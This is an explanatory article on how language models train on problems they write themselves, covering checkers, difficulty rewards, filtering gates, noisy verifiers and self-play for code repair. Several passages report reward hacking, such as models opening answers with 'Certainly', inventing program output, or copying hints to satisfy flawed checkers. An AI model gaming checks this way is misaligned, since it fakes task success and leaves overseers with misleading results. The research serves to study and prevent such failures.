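# Code executors, proof checkers and reference answers as checks on problems a model writes for its own training

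## How a model trains on problems it writes itself

Large language models improve at mathematics and programming partly by practicing on problems with known answers. In some recent training systems, the model also writes the problems. A proposer writes a problem and a solver attempts it, and both earn rewards that shape the model's further training. The proposer and solver are often the same model given different prompts. Researchers call this method self-play, a term also used for game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself.

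Go has rules that determine who won, but a problem that a language model invents comes with no such rules for judging an answer. The question may make no sense, the recorded answer may be wrong, and usually no person looks at either before training. Developers therefore rely on a checker, meaning any procedure outside the model's own judgement that tests a problem or an answer. A checker may execute code, run tests, verify a formal proof or compare an answer with one from a document. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found that most self-play research stays in fields where such checks exist, chiefly programming and mathematics.

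### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, something scores it, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training data are questions paired with known answers, and the score comes from comparing the model's answer with the known one. The model writes out its own reasoning before answering, and in the simplest case it earns 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it does not. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, which is the main saving over supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates solutions written by people or stronger models.

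In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) doubt that people can keep producing enough questions and answers as models improve, and they built a system in which the model generates its own.

### The loop

A round of self-play runs through six steps.

1. The proposer writes a candidate problem. Its prompt often includes a few problems from earlier rounds and an instruction to write something different.
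2. A gate, the rule that decides which problems enter the training pool, admits the candidate or discards it. A gate for programming problems might discard every program that crashes.
3. The system records a label, the answer against which it will grade the solver. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), for instance, a problem consists of a program and an input, and the label is the output that the program returns when a computer runs it.
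4. The solver attempts the problem several times without access to the label.
5. The checker compares each attempt with the label. The share of attempts that it accepts is the solve rate.
6. Both roles receive their rewards, and an update changes the weights.

Zhao and colleagues' procedure aims to maximise the proposer's reward plus λ times the solver's reward, averaged over the problems the proposer generates. The constant λ sets how much solving counts relative to proposing. One model fills both roles, so both rewards train the same weights.

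The experiments in *CompassPlay* (2026) use one model to write and solve problems in programming, and two separate models in theorem proving. Some systems have no outside source of labels, so they treat the solver's most frequent answer as correct. This rewards agreement without checking whether the answer is right. Yu and colleagues warn that such voting can reinforce answers that are consistent but wrong.

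### Paying the proposer for difficulty

A flat payment for every valid problem would put no pressure on the proposer to write hard ones. Zhao and colleagues instead tie the payment to the solve rate, s:

- reward = 1 − s, when s lies strictly between 0 and 1
- reward = 0, when s is exactly 0 or exactly 1

The difficulty reward, which has become a common choice, gives the proposer one minus the solver's solve rate, except that it gives zero when every attempt fails. If the solver makes eight attempts and two succeed, the solve rate is 0.25 and the proposer receives 0.75. The reward is zero when all eight succeed, because the solver had nothing left to learn from the problem, and when none succeed, because training has no successful attempt to build on.

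| Accepted attempts out of eight | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, but a problem earns the highest reward when exactly one attempt succeeds. An error can easily produce a single success.

Suppose the proposer asks how many whole numbers there are from 3 to 9, counting both ends. The answer is 7, but the proposer subtracts 3 from 9 and records 6. The solver answers 7 in seven attempts and makes the same subtraction mistake in the eighth. The checker accepts only the 6, so the solve rate is one in eight and the proposer earns a reward of 0.875. It would earn only 0.5 for a sound problem that the solver gets right in half its attempts. The wrong label also harms the solver's training, since the seven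 correct answers earn nothing and the wrong one earns 1.

The difference is smaller when averaged over many problems. If each attempt has an independent chance p of matching the label, the proposer's average reward over eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where (1 − p)⁸ is the chance that no attempt matches. If the solver makes the same error as a wrong label one time in eight, none of its attempts will match in about a third of cases. The mislabelled problem then earns about 0.53 on average, compared with just under 0.50 for the correctly labelled one. If the solver makes that error only one time in fifty, the average falls to about 0.13. Wrong labels therefore earn high rewards mainly when the solver is already prone to the same error.

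The rule also gives no reward for a sound problem that exposes a mistake the solver makes every time, because the solve rate is zero. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, found this effect in a filter that applies the same cut-off to the solver's training data, keeping only problems solved in one to seven of eight attempts. They had fine-tuned a small model to misread "the k-th smallest" by counting from zero. Most of the relevant problems had correct labels, but the solver almost never produced the correct answer, so few of them passed the filter. In one run, six rounds of training reduced the misreading only from 100% to 96% of sampled test answers. In another run, with a different mix of topics, it fell to 61% after a slow start, and the researchers could not explain why.

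Some evidence suggests that proposers drift under this kind of reward. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), existing methods generally score a problem only by how often the solver passes it, and over long runs the proposer collapses to artificially complex problems that are useless for learning. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a related pattern in several systems, which improve rapidly at first and then become unstable as the problems become trivial or unsolvable. One response is to attach conditions to the reward. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which applies the method to optimisation problems, the proposer's reward is the product of separate scores for validity, correctness and structure, so an invalid problem gets zero however hard it looks.

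Another response would be to stop rewarding the proposer. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the average benchmark score of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 46.8 to 45.4. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that a developer who distrusts the difficulty reward could drop it with a modest loss in performance.

### Four faults, and three places to catch them

A proposed problem can be ambiguous, with several defensible answers. Suppose a task gives the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and asks for the value at 3. Doubling gives 6, while powers of two give 8. Zhao and colleagues face this ambiguity when they ask the solver to reconstruct a program from examples, because infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples. They add a short description, written by the proposer, to narrow the choice. They do not constrain what the description contains, so how much it helps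 depends on how well the proposer writes it.

A mislabelled problem has a clear answer, but the recorded answer is wrong. For example, the counting question above is mislabelled if its recorded answer is 6 instead of 7.

Problems can also be unsolvable or trivial. No even prime number is greater than 2, so a request for one has no correct answer, and a capable model learns nothing from being asked for 1 + 1. The difficulty reward discourages both kinds by giving zero for problems that are never solved or always solved. But if an unsolvable problem has a label anyway, one lucky guess at that label makes the problem look very hard and gives the proposer a reward of 0.875.

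Finally, a problem is gameable if the checker accepts attempts that do not do the task. For example, if the task is to write a sorting function and the only test is a list already in order, a function that returns its input unchanged will pass. This is a verification gap, a difference between what the checker tests and what the problem was supposed to test. Zhao and colleagues guard against one version of it in their reconstruction tasks. They show the solver half of the input–output pairs and grade its program on the hidden ones as well, so a program that merely stores the visible pairs will fail.

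A checker can act when the system admits a problem, produces its label, or grades an attempt. Checks at admission remove problems that visibly fail, such as programs that crash. Checks on the label matter because proposers are often wrong about their own problems. Chauhan and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model write short programs and state what each would print. Even on programs unrelated to the errors under study, the stated output differed from the actual output more than 40% of the time. Running the program replaces the proposer's claim with a computed label.

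A problem with several correct answers can still be graded if the rule accepts any of them. For example, Zhao and colleagues ask the solver for an input that makes a program return a given output, and more than one input may work. They run the program on the solver's input and accept it if the output matches.

Their system uses a Python executor at all three points. Other designs check less, and a check at one point does not make up for a missing check at another. For example, if a design confirms only that a program runs and takes the label from the proposer's own prediction, wrong predictions become training labels.

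### Why agreement between the two roles proves little

Sharing weights between proposer and solver can give a model more practice. In *Evolve on Graph* (2026), one model searches a network of linked facts both to write questions and to answer them, so it practices searching in both roles. The drawback is that it also makes the same mistakes in both.

Agreement between the proposer and the solver is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when their errors are independent. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of problems, their errors are independent, and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten possibilities. Both are right on 64% of problems, and they give the same wrong answer on only 0.4%, so when they agree, the answer is correct more than 99% of the time. If they instead make the same mistakes on the same problems, they always agree, and the answer is correct 80% of the time, as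 it would be if only one of them had answered. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and a developer cannot tell where from the agreement rate alone.

False agreement occurs when the solver's answer matches the label but both are wrong. *False Frontiers* (2026), which studies models that search for information, describes how agreement can rise during training because the two roles reinforce the same incorrect labels.

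Executing code does not necessarily keep a model's errors out of its training labels. Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to read "at most n" as "less than n", then had it write one-sentence specifications and programs that implemented them. The executor ran each program to produce the label, while the solver saw only the specification and the input. In all 1,302 of these tasks that they audited, the label reflected the misreading. After three rounds of training on these labels, the solver gave the correct answer in at most 3% of samples on test questions where the two readings differ. When a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning wrote the programs instead, the solver was correct in 23% to 58% of samples.

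The researchers planted the error deliberately, and they acknowledge that the first result is close to true by construction. They also knew in advance that the earlier copy was free of the error, which a developer dealing with unknown errors would not know. Still, the experiment shows the limit of the outside check. In a companion test, the model had a naturally occurring false belief about how Python rounds numbers, and training on labels produced by running code cut it from about 61% of sampled answers to 4%. Running code can settle how Python rounds but not what an English sentence means, and in this loop the same model interpreted the sentence in both roles.

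Giving the two roles separate weights helps less than it might seem to. *CompassPlay* uses separate proposer and solver models in its theorem-proving experiments, but both start as copies of the same pretrained model, with the same errors. Chauhan and colleagues also cite research in which models from different families make correlated mistakes.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea of an agent that invents its own problems is older than language models. In *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber (2011) recalls a system from 1997–2002 in which two modules proposed experiments, written as programs, and bet on the results. The system settled each accepted bet by running the program, and the winner took the loser's stake. POWERPLAY itself searches for a new task together with a change to the solver. It accepts the pair only after a "correctness demonstration" that the old solver cannot do the new task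 and that the changed solver can do it and every earlier task.

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, brought the arrangement closer to its present form. They divided an agent into two parts with separate weights, Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by carrying out a series of actions, which Bob must then repeat or undo. Bob loses reward for every step taken. Alice's reward is proportional to how many more steps Bob takes than Alice, and never falls below zero. If Bob fails, Bob's step count is set to the number of steps that were left in the episode when Alice finished. With a limit of 30 steps, Alice earns 20 units for a 5-step task that Bob fails, but only 10 for a 10-step task that Bob fails. This rule pushes Alice toward the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do.

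Unlike the difficulty reward, this scheme rewards the proposer even when the solver fails completely. This is safe, at least where Bob has to repeat Alice's actions from the same starting point, because Alice has already shown that the task is possible. A language model can write a problem without showing that it has an answer, so eight failed attempts may mean that the problem is hard or that it has no answer.

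## Filtering problems compared with correcting rewards

A developer can try to fix a failing self-play system with a stricter gate, which keeps faulty problems out of the training pool, or with a different reward, which changes how the system scores answers to the problems already in it. Researchers have mostly worked on the reward, for instance by adding penalties for overconfident wrong answers. *Survive or Collapse* compares the two approaches in a single system and favours the gate. Training stayed stable under every reward the researchers tried when the gate was strict, and they concluded that no reward was enough without a strict gate. The second conclusion needs qualifying in light of their own results, and work by others raises doubts about the first.

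### Seven versions of one training loop

The researchers used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, as both proposer and solver. The solver makes 16 attempts to predict the output of each proposed Python program. Training ran for up to 700 steps. The researchers varied three parts of the loop:

- **The gate.** With the gate on, a problem enters the pool only if its program runs and returns the same output twice. With the gate off, any response that the system can parse as a problem enters.
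- **The solver's reward.** One version compares each answer with the executor's output. The other is a self-consistency reward, which depends only on how many of the 16 answers agree.
- **The proposer's reward.** This is one minus the solve rate, estimated from eight fresh attempts. The system measures the solve rate against either the executor's output or the output that the proposer claimed its program would give.

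They repeated the experiment with a small artificial language that avoids several complications of Python. It has 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else, which act on two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(x, ADD(x, y)) gives 4 when x is 1 and y is 3. Every valid expression gives a single whole number, and the model had not seen the language in pretraining.

| Gate | Solver's reward based on | Proposer's reward based on | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
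|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

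In Python, altering the rewards while the gate was on changed accuracy by at most four points. Removing the gate lowered accuracy by more than 65 points and left the model far worse than before training. Models trained without the gate also got worse at two tasks outside the training loop, working out a program's input from its output and writing code, while models trained with the gate improved at both.

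### Agreement on a wrong answer

Without the gate, the solvers that earned rewards for agreement came to agree on wrong answers. The reward for a single answer is

reward = k / n

where n is the number of answers in the group and k is the number that match this one, counting itself. Suppose that ten of the 16 answers are the same and the other six all differ. Each of the ten earns 10/16, or 0.625, and each of the six earns 1/16, or 0.0625. The average is 0.41. If all 16 answers are identical, every one earns 1.0, even if they are all wrong.

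The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns these rewards into updates by comparing attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the ten matching answers score about +0.77 and the six others about −1.29. The update makes the common answer more likely and the rest less likely. If the common answer is wrong and one of the six is right, training makes the correct answer less likely.

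Repeated updates of this kind can make all 16 answers the same. Every answer then earns the same reward, so the reward no longer changes the model. For example, a solver that answered "0" to every problem would earn a perfect reward even though almost none of its answers were correct.

The researchers track this failure by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its average self-consistency reward. The gap is 1.0 when all 16 answers are identical and wrong, and zero when they are identical and right. It can also be negative. If the ten matching answers in the example are right and the other six are wrong, accuracy is 0.625, the average reward is 0.41, and the gap is −0.21. In Python without the gate, the gap rose to about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps in both runs that used the self-consistency reward, but it stayed low with the gate on.

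### Programs with no settled answer

The solvers graded on true outputs could not earn reward by agreeing on a wrong answer, but without the gate they also collapsed in Python. They collapsed because the proposer began to write programs whose output depended on random ordering, how the computer displays decimals, or side effects.

Python can store a set of words in a different order each time it runs, so a program that turns the set into a list may return a different list each time. The executor records one of these lists as the label, and even a solver that reasons perfectly can match it only by luck. Once such programs fill the pool, the reward stops distinguishing good reasoning from bad. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty makes this worse, because few attempts match an unpredictable output and the program therefore counts as difficult.

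Grading against the correct answer does not help when a problem has no single correct answer, such as when a program's output varies between runs. The filter removes many of these programs by running each one twice, but two matching outputs don't guarantee that a third would match.

### A better-informed proposer and a faster collapse

The two Python runs with a self-consistency solver and no gate differed only in the proposer's reward. Counterintuitively, the run whose proposer was scored against true outputs collapsed in fewer steps than the run whose proposer was scored against its own claims. Both ended with almost no correct answers.

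The researchers call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that access to true outputs leads the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts agree most easily. Since the solver is rewarded only for agreement among its attempts, the cleaner problems lead it to settle on a wrong answer sooner.

There is little evidence for this mechanism. The researchers also argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clean problems speed up the collapse. In the small language, the proposer with access to true outputs also ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The experiment does support a narrower conclusion, that giving the proposer access to the truth does not protect a solver that lacks it.

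### A gate that leaks

In practice, a filter will sometimes let a faulty problem through. To measure the effect, the researchers admitted fixed shares, from 0% to 100%, of the programs that failed the execution check. They used the version of the loop in which neither role's reward depends on true outputs.

The gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy first widened at a leak rate of 5%, from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind barely changed at that rate, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

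This collapse did not show in a broader average over several kinds of test problem, which was 0.313 before training and 0.329 after training at the 40% leak rate. A developer who compared only these two numbers would conclude that training had done no harm. Training with a strict gate raised the same average to 0.619, which shows how much the model had failed to learn at the 40% leak rate.

A strict gate can also leave the solver with too few new problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems still qualified for the pool. In the run where both roles used true outputs, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly on stored problems until about step 440, and then stagnated. Loosening the gate to leak rates of up to 20% did not raise the share of qualifying problems. The researchers attribute the shortage mainly to problems being too easy or too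 hard for the solver, and they suggest occasionally adding problems from outside the loop.

Another run kept the gate strict for 150 steps before introducing a 5% leak. Its accuracy was similar to the strict run's until step 400, but at step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier sweep, in which a 5% leak from the start barely reduced accuracy. Chance variation between runs may explain the discrepancy, but the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, so there is no way to tell.

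### How far the gate's advantage holds

The claim that no reward suffices without the gate is true of the Python runs but not of the small language, where the two ungated solvers graded on true outputs finished at accuracies of 0.50 and 0.58, close to the starting 0.53. The researchers explain that programs in this language cannot have several possible outputs, so no gate is needed to exclude them.

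That explanation narrows the claim. Training needs problems with settled answers, which can come from a filter or from the language the proposer writes in. Once the answers are settled, the reward matters a great deal. Among the ungated runs in the small language, those graded on true outputs kept accuracy at 0.50 or above, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 0.38 and 0.18.

Each run was tested on 150 problems, so each figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The two collapses are too large to be sampling error, but the difference between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it could be. It is therefore unclear whether the truth-graded solvers learned anything without the gate. The study also used only one 4-billion-parameter model. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the large, consistent contrast in Python, but the finer comparisons each depend on single runs.

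The other half of the claim, that a strict gate is enough under any reward, is also open to question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checkers that make mistakes. It reports that self-generated rewards, including rewards for matching the majority answer, collapse when training runs long enough on ordinary training sets. Even the most stable settings collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps, which is longer than any run in *Survive or Collapse*. In one case, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. A gate may therefore only delay this kind of failure.

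The gains from a reward may also depend on the choice of model. In *Survive or Collapse*, with the gate on, rewarding agreement alone raised Python accuracy from 0.14 to 0.67, even though this reward is computed without the correct answers. But Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark, against 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Training may bring out skills the model already had, or the model may have seen the benchmark before. None of the seven versions in *Survive or Collapse* used random rewards, so its results cannot show how much of the improvement came from rewarding agreement.

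Filtering also has to be accurate to be worthwhile. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a checking tool accepted were correct. Using the tool's verdicts to give some votes more weight improved on plain majority voting for every combination of model and benchmark, but using them to discard answers made training worse. That filter removed answers rather than problems, but any filter that often rejects good material carries the same risk.

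### Measuring a noisy checker

A larger body of research asks how much checker error a model can tolerate when the problems are fixed in advance. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a checker's quality with Youden's index, J:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A perfect checker accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones, so J is 1. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. A coin toss accepts half of each, so J is 0. When J is negative, a wrong answer is more likely to earn a reward than a correct one.

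The index matters because GRPO responds to differences in reward within a group. Suppose the solver is right half the time and the checker has a J of 0.7, as in the example above. Correct answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong answers 0.2, so they are 0.35 above and below the overall mean of 0.55. With a perfect checker, they would be 0.5 above and below the mean. The checker's errors reduce the signal to 70% of its full size, but it still favors correct answers.

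Rad and colleagues express this as an equation for p, the probability that the model gives a wrong answer. In its simplest form,

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right apart from J is positive while p lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides whether errors become rarer or more common. The size of J affects the speed. By the researchers' estimate, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. They sum up the prediction as "rate, not fate": a noisy checker slows learning down but does not change where it ends.

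They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the checker's verdicts. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
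| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The two rows with a J of 0.3 also suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones. The "not fate" part of the prediction remains unproven, because the experiment stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind. Even in the researchers' theory, noise can lower the final accuracy as well as slow the approach to it if training penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Many systems use such a penalty, including the one in *Survive or Collapse*.

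In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how lower rates of noise affect training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and gave each problem a set probability of having the test results for all its attempts reversed together. Other researchers often cite this work for the finding that training tolerates 15% noise. In the revised results, average scores were within one percentage point of the clean run at noise rates up to 20%, and about two points below it at 30%. But at 20% noise, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

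Reversing a whole group is also a relatively mild error. It turns a useful update into an equally strong one in the wrong direction, so at a noise rate of 20%, four out of five updates still go in the right direction. Errors in individual attempts scramble the ranking within a group, and they appeared to do more damage. With 10% noise of this kind, the best score was 0.864, though from only two runs, compared with 0.891 for whole-group noise and 0.900 for no noise.

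### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

The noise in these experiments is random, so a model cannot learn to trigger it. Real checkers tend to repeat the same mistake in the same circumstances. Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied the difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by building specific flaws into a checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final result, and the same was true when the checker consistently rejected some correct answers. When it rejected every answer written in English, for instance, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

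Consistently accepting wrong answers did more harm. In one test, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and otherwise reasoned much as before, so its accuracy stopped improving at a middling level. When the word was "python" instead, the model began writing code it could not run and making up the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

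The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. The outcomes depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and whether the behaviour that came with it helped or hindered correct reasoning.

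Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that such a failure can go unnoticed. They trained a small model to replace a sequence of digits according to set rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to pass. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

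Youden's index, J, would have given no warning. It was positive, because the checker accepted every correct answer and rejected some wrong ones. Before this training, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that would pass the checker and 40% wrong answers that would fail. If the model reproduced that mixture, the checker would accept three in seven of its wrong answers, giving a J of about 0.57. Under the theory for random errors, training with a checker with that J should steadily improve the model.

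Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the training records alone can reliably detect wrong answers that the checker accepted. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the records would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or many were wrong. Detecting the difference requires outside information about which answers are right. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of test answers were correct. The audits in this experiment were always accurate, which real ones may not be.

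The same limit applies to the gap between reward and accuracy in *Survive or Collapse*. Measuring that gap requires the true outputs, which the researchers got from an executor. A developer who rewards agreement because they have no source of true outputs cannot measure it.

### Why self-play may tolerate less noise

*Survive or Collapse* applies Youden's index (J) to its leaking gate, which admits every valid program and some invalid ones. When the gate admits 40% of invalid programs, J is 0.6. Accuracy collapsed at that level, although the theory predicts learning whenever J is above zero. The researchers therefore conclude that self-play needs a much more accurate filter than training on fixed problems does.

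The comparison has two weaknesses. Rad and colleagues use J to describe a checker that marks answers, whereas the gate decides which problems to admit. The leak experiment also rewarded its solver for agreement among answers, and that reward can be wrong too. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the ten matching answers are wrong and one of the other six is right. The correct answer earns 0.0625, while the wrong ones earn 0.4375 on average. The difference, which plays the same role as J, is −0.375. On problems like this, the theory for fixed problems already predicts that training will make the model worse.

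There are still good reasons to expect self-play to be more fragile. The first is that the proposer can change the mix of problems, which cannot happen when the set of problems is fixed. Suppose 20% of its programs are invalid and the gate admits 5% of those. Invalid programs then make up about 1.2% of what enters the pool. If the proposer's reward leads it to write invalid programs 80% of the time, their share rises to about 17%, even though the gate is just as accurate.

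Faulty problems also stay in the pool. In *Survive or Collapse*, the pool holds up to 16,384 problems and the solver keeps returning to old ones, so an ambiguous program can mislead it each time. By contrast, Plesner and colleagues drew new noise whenever a problem came up again, so a problem whose results were reversed once would usually have correct results the next time.

Errors in self-play often reflect the model's own mistakes, particularly when the proposer supplies the labels. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced correct labels with wrong answers the model had given. Replacing 10% of the labels lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points across five mathematics benchmarks, and replacing all of them lowered scores by 9.8. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked. Adjusting training updates for known error rates did not fix the problem, even when the researchers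 supplied the true rates.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the loop. That would require two runs with the same leak rate and a solver graded on true outputs. One would let the proposer keep learning, and the other would train the solver on a fixed set of problems the proposer wrote beforehand.

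## When the model also writes the tests

In many programming tasks, the solver writes a whole program instead of giving a single answer, and the usual way to grade the program is to run it against tests. A test pairs an input with the output the program should return. If the proposer writes the tests as well as the problem, running the code shows only whether the program and the tests agree, not which of them is right.

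Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the solver produces three programs. One is correct. Another returns the last number in the list. The third keeps a running maximum that starts at zero, so it wrongly returns zero when every number is negative. Four possible tests would grade them as follows.

| Input | Expected output | Last number | Running maximum from zero | Correct program |
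|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| −4, −9 | −4 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| −4, −9 | −9 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The test in the top row is correct but weak, since both wrong programs pass it. The test in the bottom row is wrong because its author ignored the minus signs, so it rejects the correct program and accepts the one that returns the last number.

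Asking the model for stronger tests may not help if it has a blind spot about which inputs matter. After Chauhan and colleagues partly corrected their model's misreading of "at most n", it developed a new error on lists that do not contain n. Asked how many numbers in 2, 5, 9 are at most 7, for instance, it might count the 9. By the third round, 18% to 38% of its answers on such lists were too high. The proposers had almost never written a case of this kind (4 of 10,924 tasks). When the researchers explicitly asked a proposer with the misreading for such cases, it produced none in the 2,061 tasks that they could check, while the original model produced them in 27% of its tasks. The examples used to plant the misreading always included n in the list, which may have caused the blind spot.

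### Puzzles that contain their own test

Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, avoided any mismatch between a problem and its test by using the test itself as the problem, with no separate English description. Each problem is a programming puzzle, a short Python function that returns True or False, and a solution is any program whose output makes the function return True. In one puzzle, the output must be a whole number c such that c + 50000 equals 174653.

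A puzzle can still be pointless, for example if its function returns True for every input. The researchers therefore discarded whole-number puzzles that any number from −10 to 100 would solve, along with duplicates and puzzles that were not valid Python. These filters removed about half of what the model wrote, but they are lenient enough that the subtraction puzzle above would pass.

The model received samples from a set of 155 human-written puzzles and wrote new ones in the same style. It then made 128 attempts to solve each new puzzle, and a Python interpreter checked every attempt with a one-second time limit. Up to eight correct solutions per puzzle went into the training data.

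The largest model the researchers trained, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, initially solved 7.5% of 228 test puzzles within 100 attempts. After training on a million of its own verified solutions, it solved 20.6%. To measure how much checking solutions with the interpreter helped, the researchers also trained the model on puzzles and solutions from Codex, a stronger OpenAI model. Training on unchecked solutions raised its score from 7.5% to 21.5%, while training on checked ones raised it to 38.2%.

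The proposer in this system earned no reward for difficulty, so training did not push it towards puzzles that slipped past the filters. Later systems do reward the proposer for difficulty, and they need more elaborate checks.

### Planting bugs and repairing them

Most programming work consists of changing large existing programs, which short puzzles do not resemble. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, a project led from Meta, brought self-play to software repair. One model plays both roles. The proposer receives a code repository with everything installed, but no instructions for running its tests. It plants a bug and hands over five files:

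- a patch that introduces the bug
- a list of the relevant test files
- a script that runs those tests
- a program that converts the results into a pass or fail for each test
- a second patch that deletes or weakens tests so that they no longer expose the bug

The solver starts from the buggy code with the weakened tests. Its instructions are mainly the second patch in reverse, which shows the tests the repair must pass.

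The proposer chooses the tests and writes the code that runs them, but the expected behaviour comes from the original repository. Every test file must already exist there, and the system restores the original versions before it grades a repair.

Before the solver sees a bug, the system runs seven consistency checks:

1. The listed test files exist in the original repository and include every file that the weakening patch touches.
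2. The results program reliably converts raw output into a pass or fail for each test.
3. The test script produces passing tests on the original code, and there are enough of them.
4. The bug patch changes a minimum number of files.
5. A minimum number of tests that used to pass now fail.
6. Some of the failing tests pass once the weakening patch is in place.
7. Every changed file contributes to the failure.

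The last check stops the proposer from adding irrelevant edits to reach the minimum number of changed files. Suppose a bug changes files X and Y. The system starts from the fully buggy code, restores only X, and runs the original tests. If at least one failing test passes, X contributes to the bug. The system then does the same for Y, and it rejects the bug if either file makes no difference. This rule can also reject a genuine bug, because if X and Y each break the same test and no other, restoring only one file leaves that test failing.

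The proposer's reward depends on these checks and on the solve rate, s:

- reward = −1 if any consistency check fails
- reward = −0.8 if s is exactly 0 or exactly 1
- reward = 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The reward for a bug that the solver fixes in one of eight attempts is 0.775. It drops to 0.1 for four fixes and −0.125 for five, whereas the difficulty reward in *Absolute Zero* never falls below zero. The solver gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

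A bug that the solver rarely fixes is risky for the proposer, because all eight attempts may easily fail. If the solver has a chance p of fixing a bug on each attempt, the proposer's average reward is 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸. This is highest when p is about 0.26, close to the paper's estimate of around 0.2.

The solver did almost as well when Wei and colleagues dropped the difficulty part of the reward and rewarded the proposer only for passing the consistency checks. They suspect that a solve rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the proposer to learn much from. The proposer's instructions had a clearer effect. When simply prompted to introduce bugs, the proposer tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver improved least. The solver improved most when the proposer was prompted to remove substantial pieces of code or to undo past changes recorded in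 the project's history.

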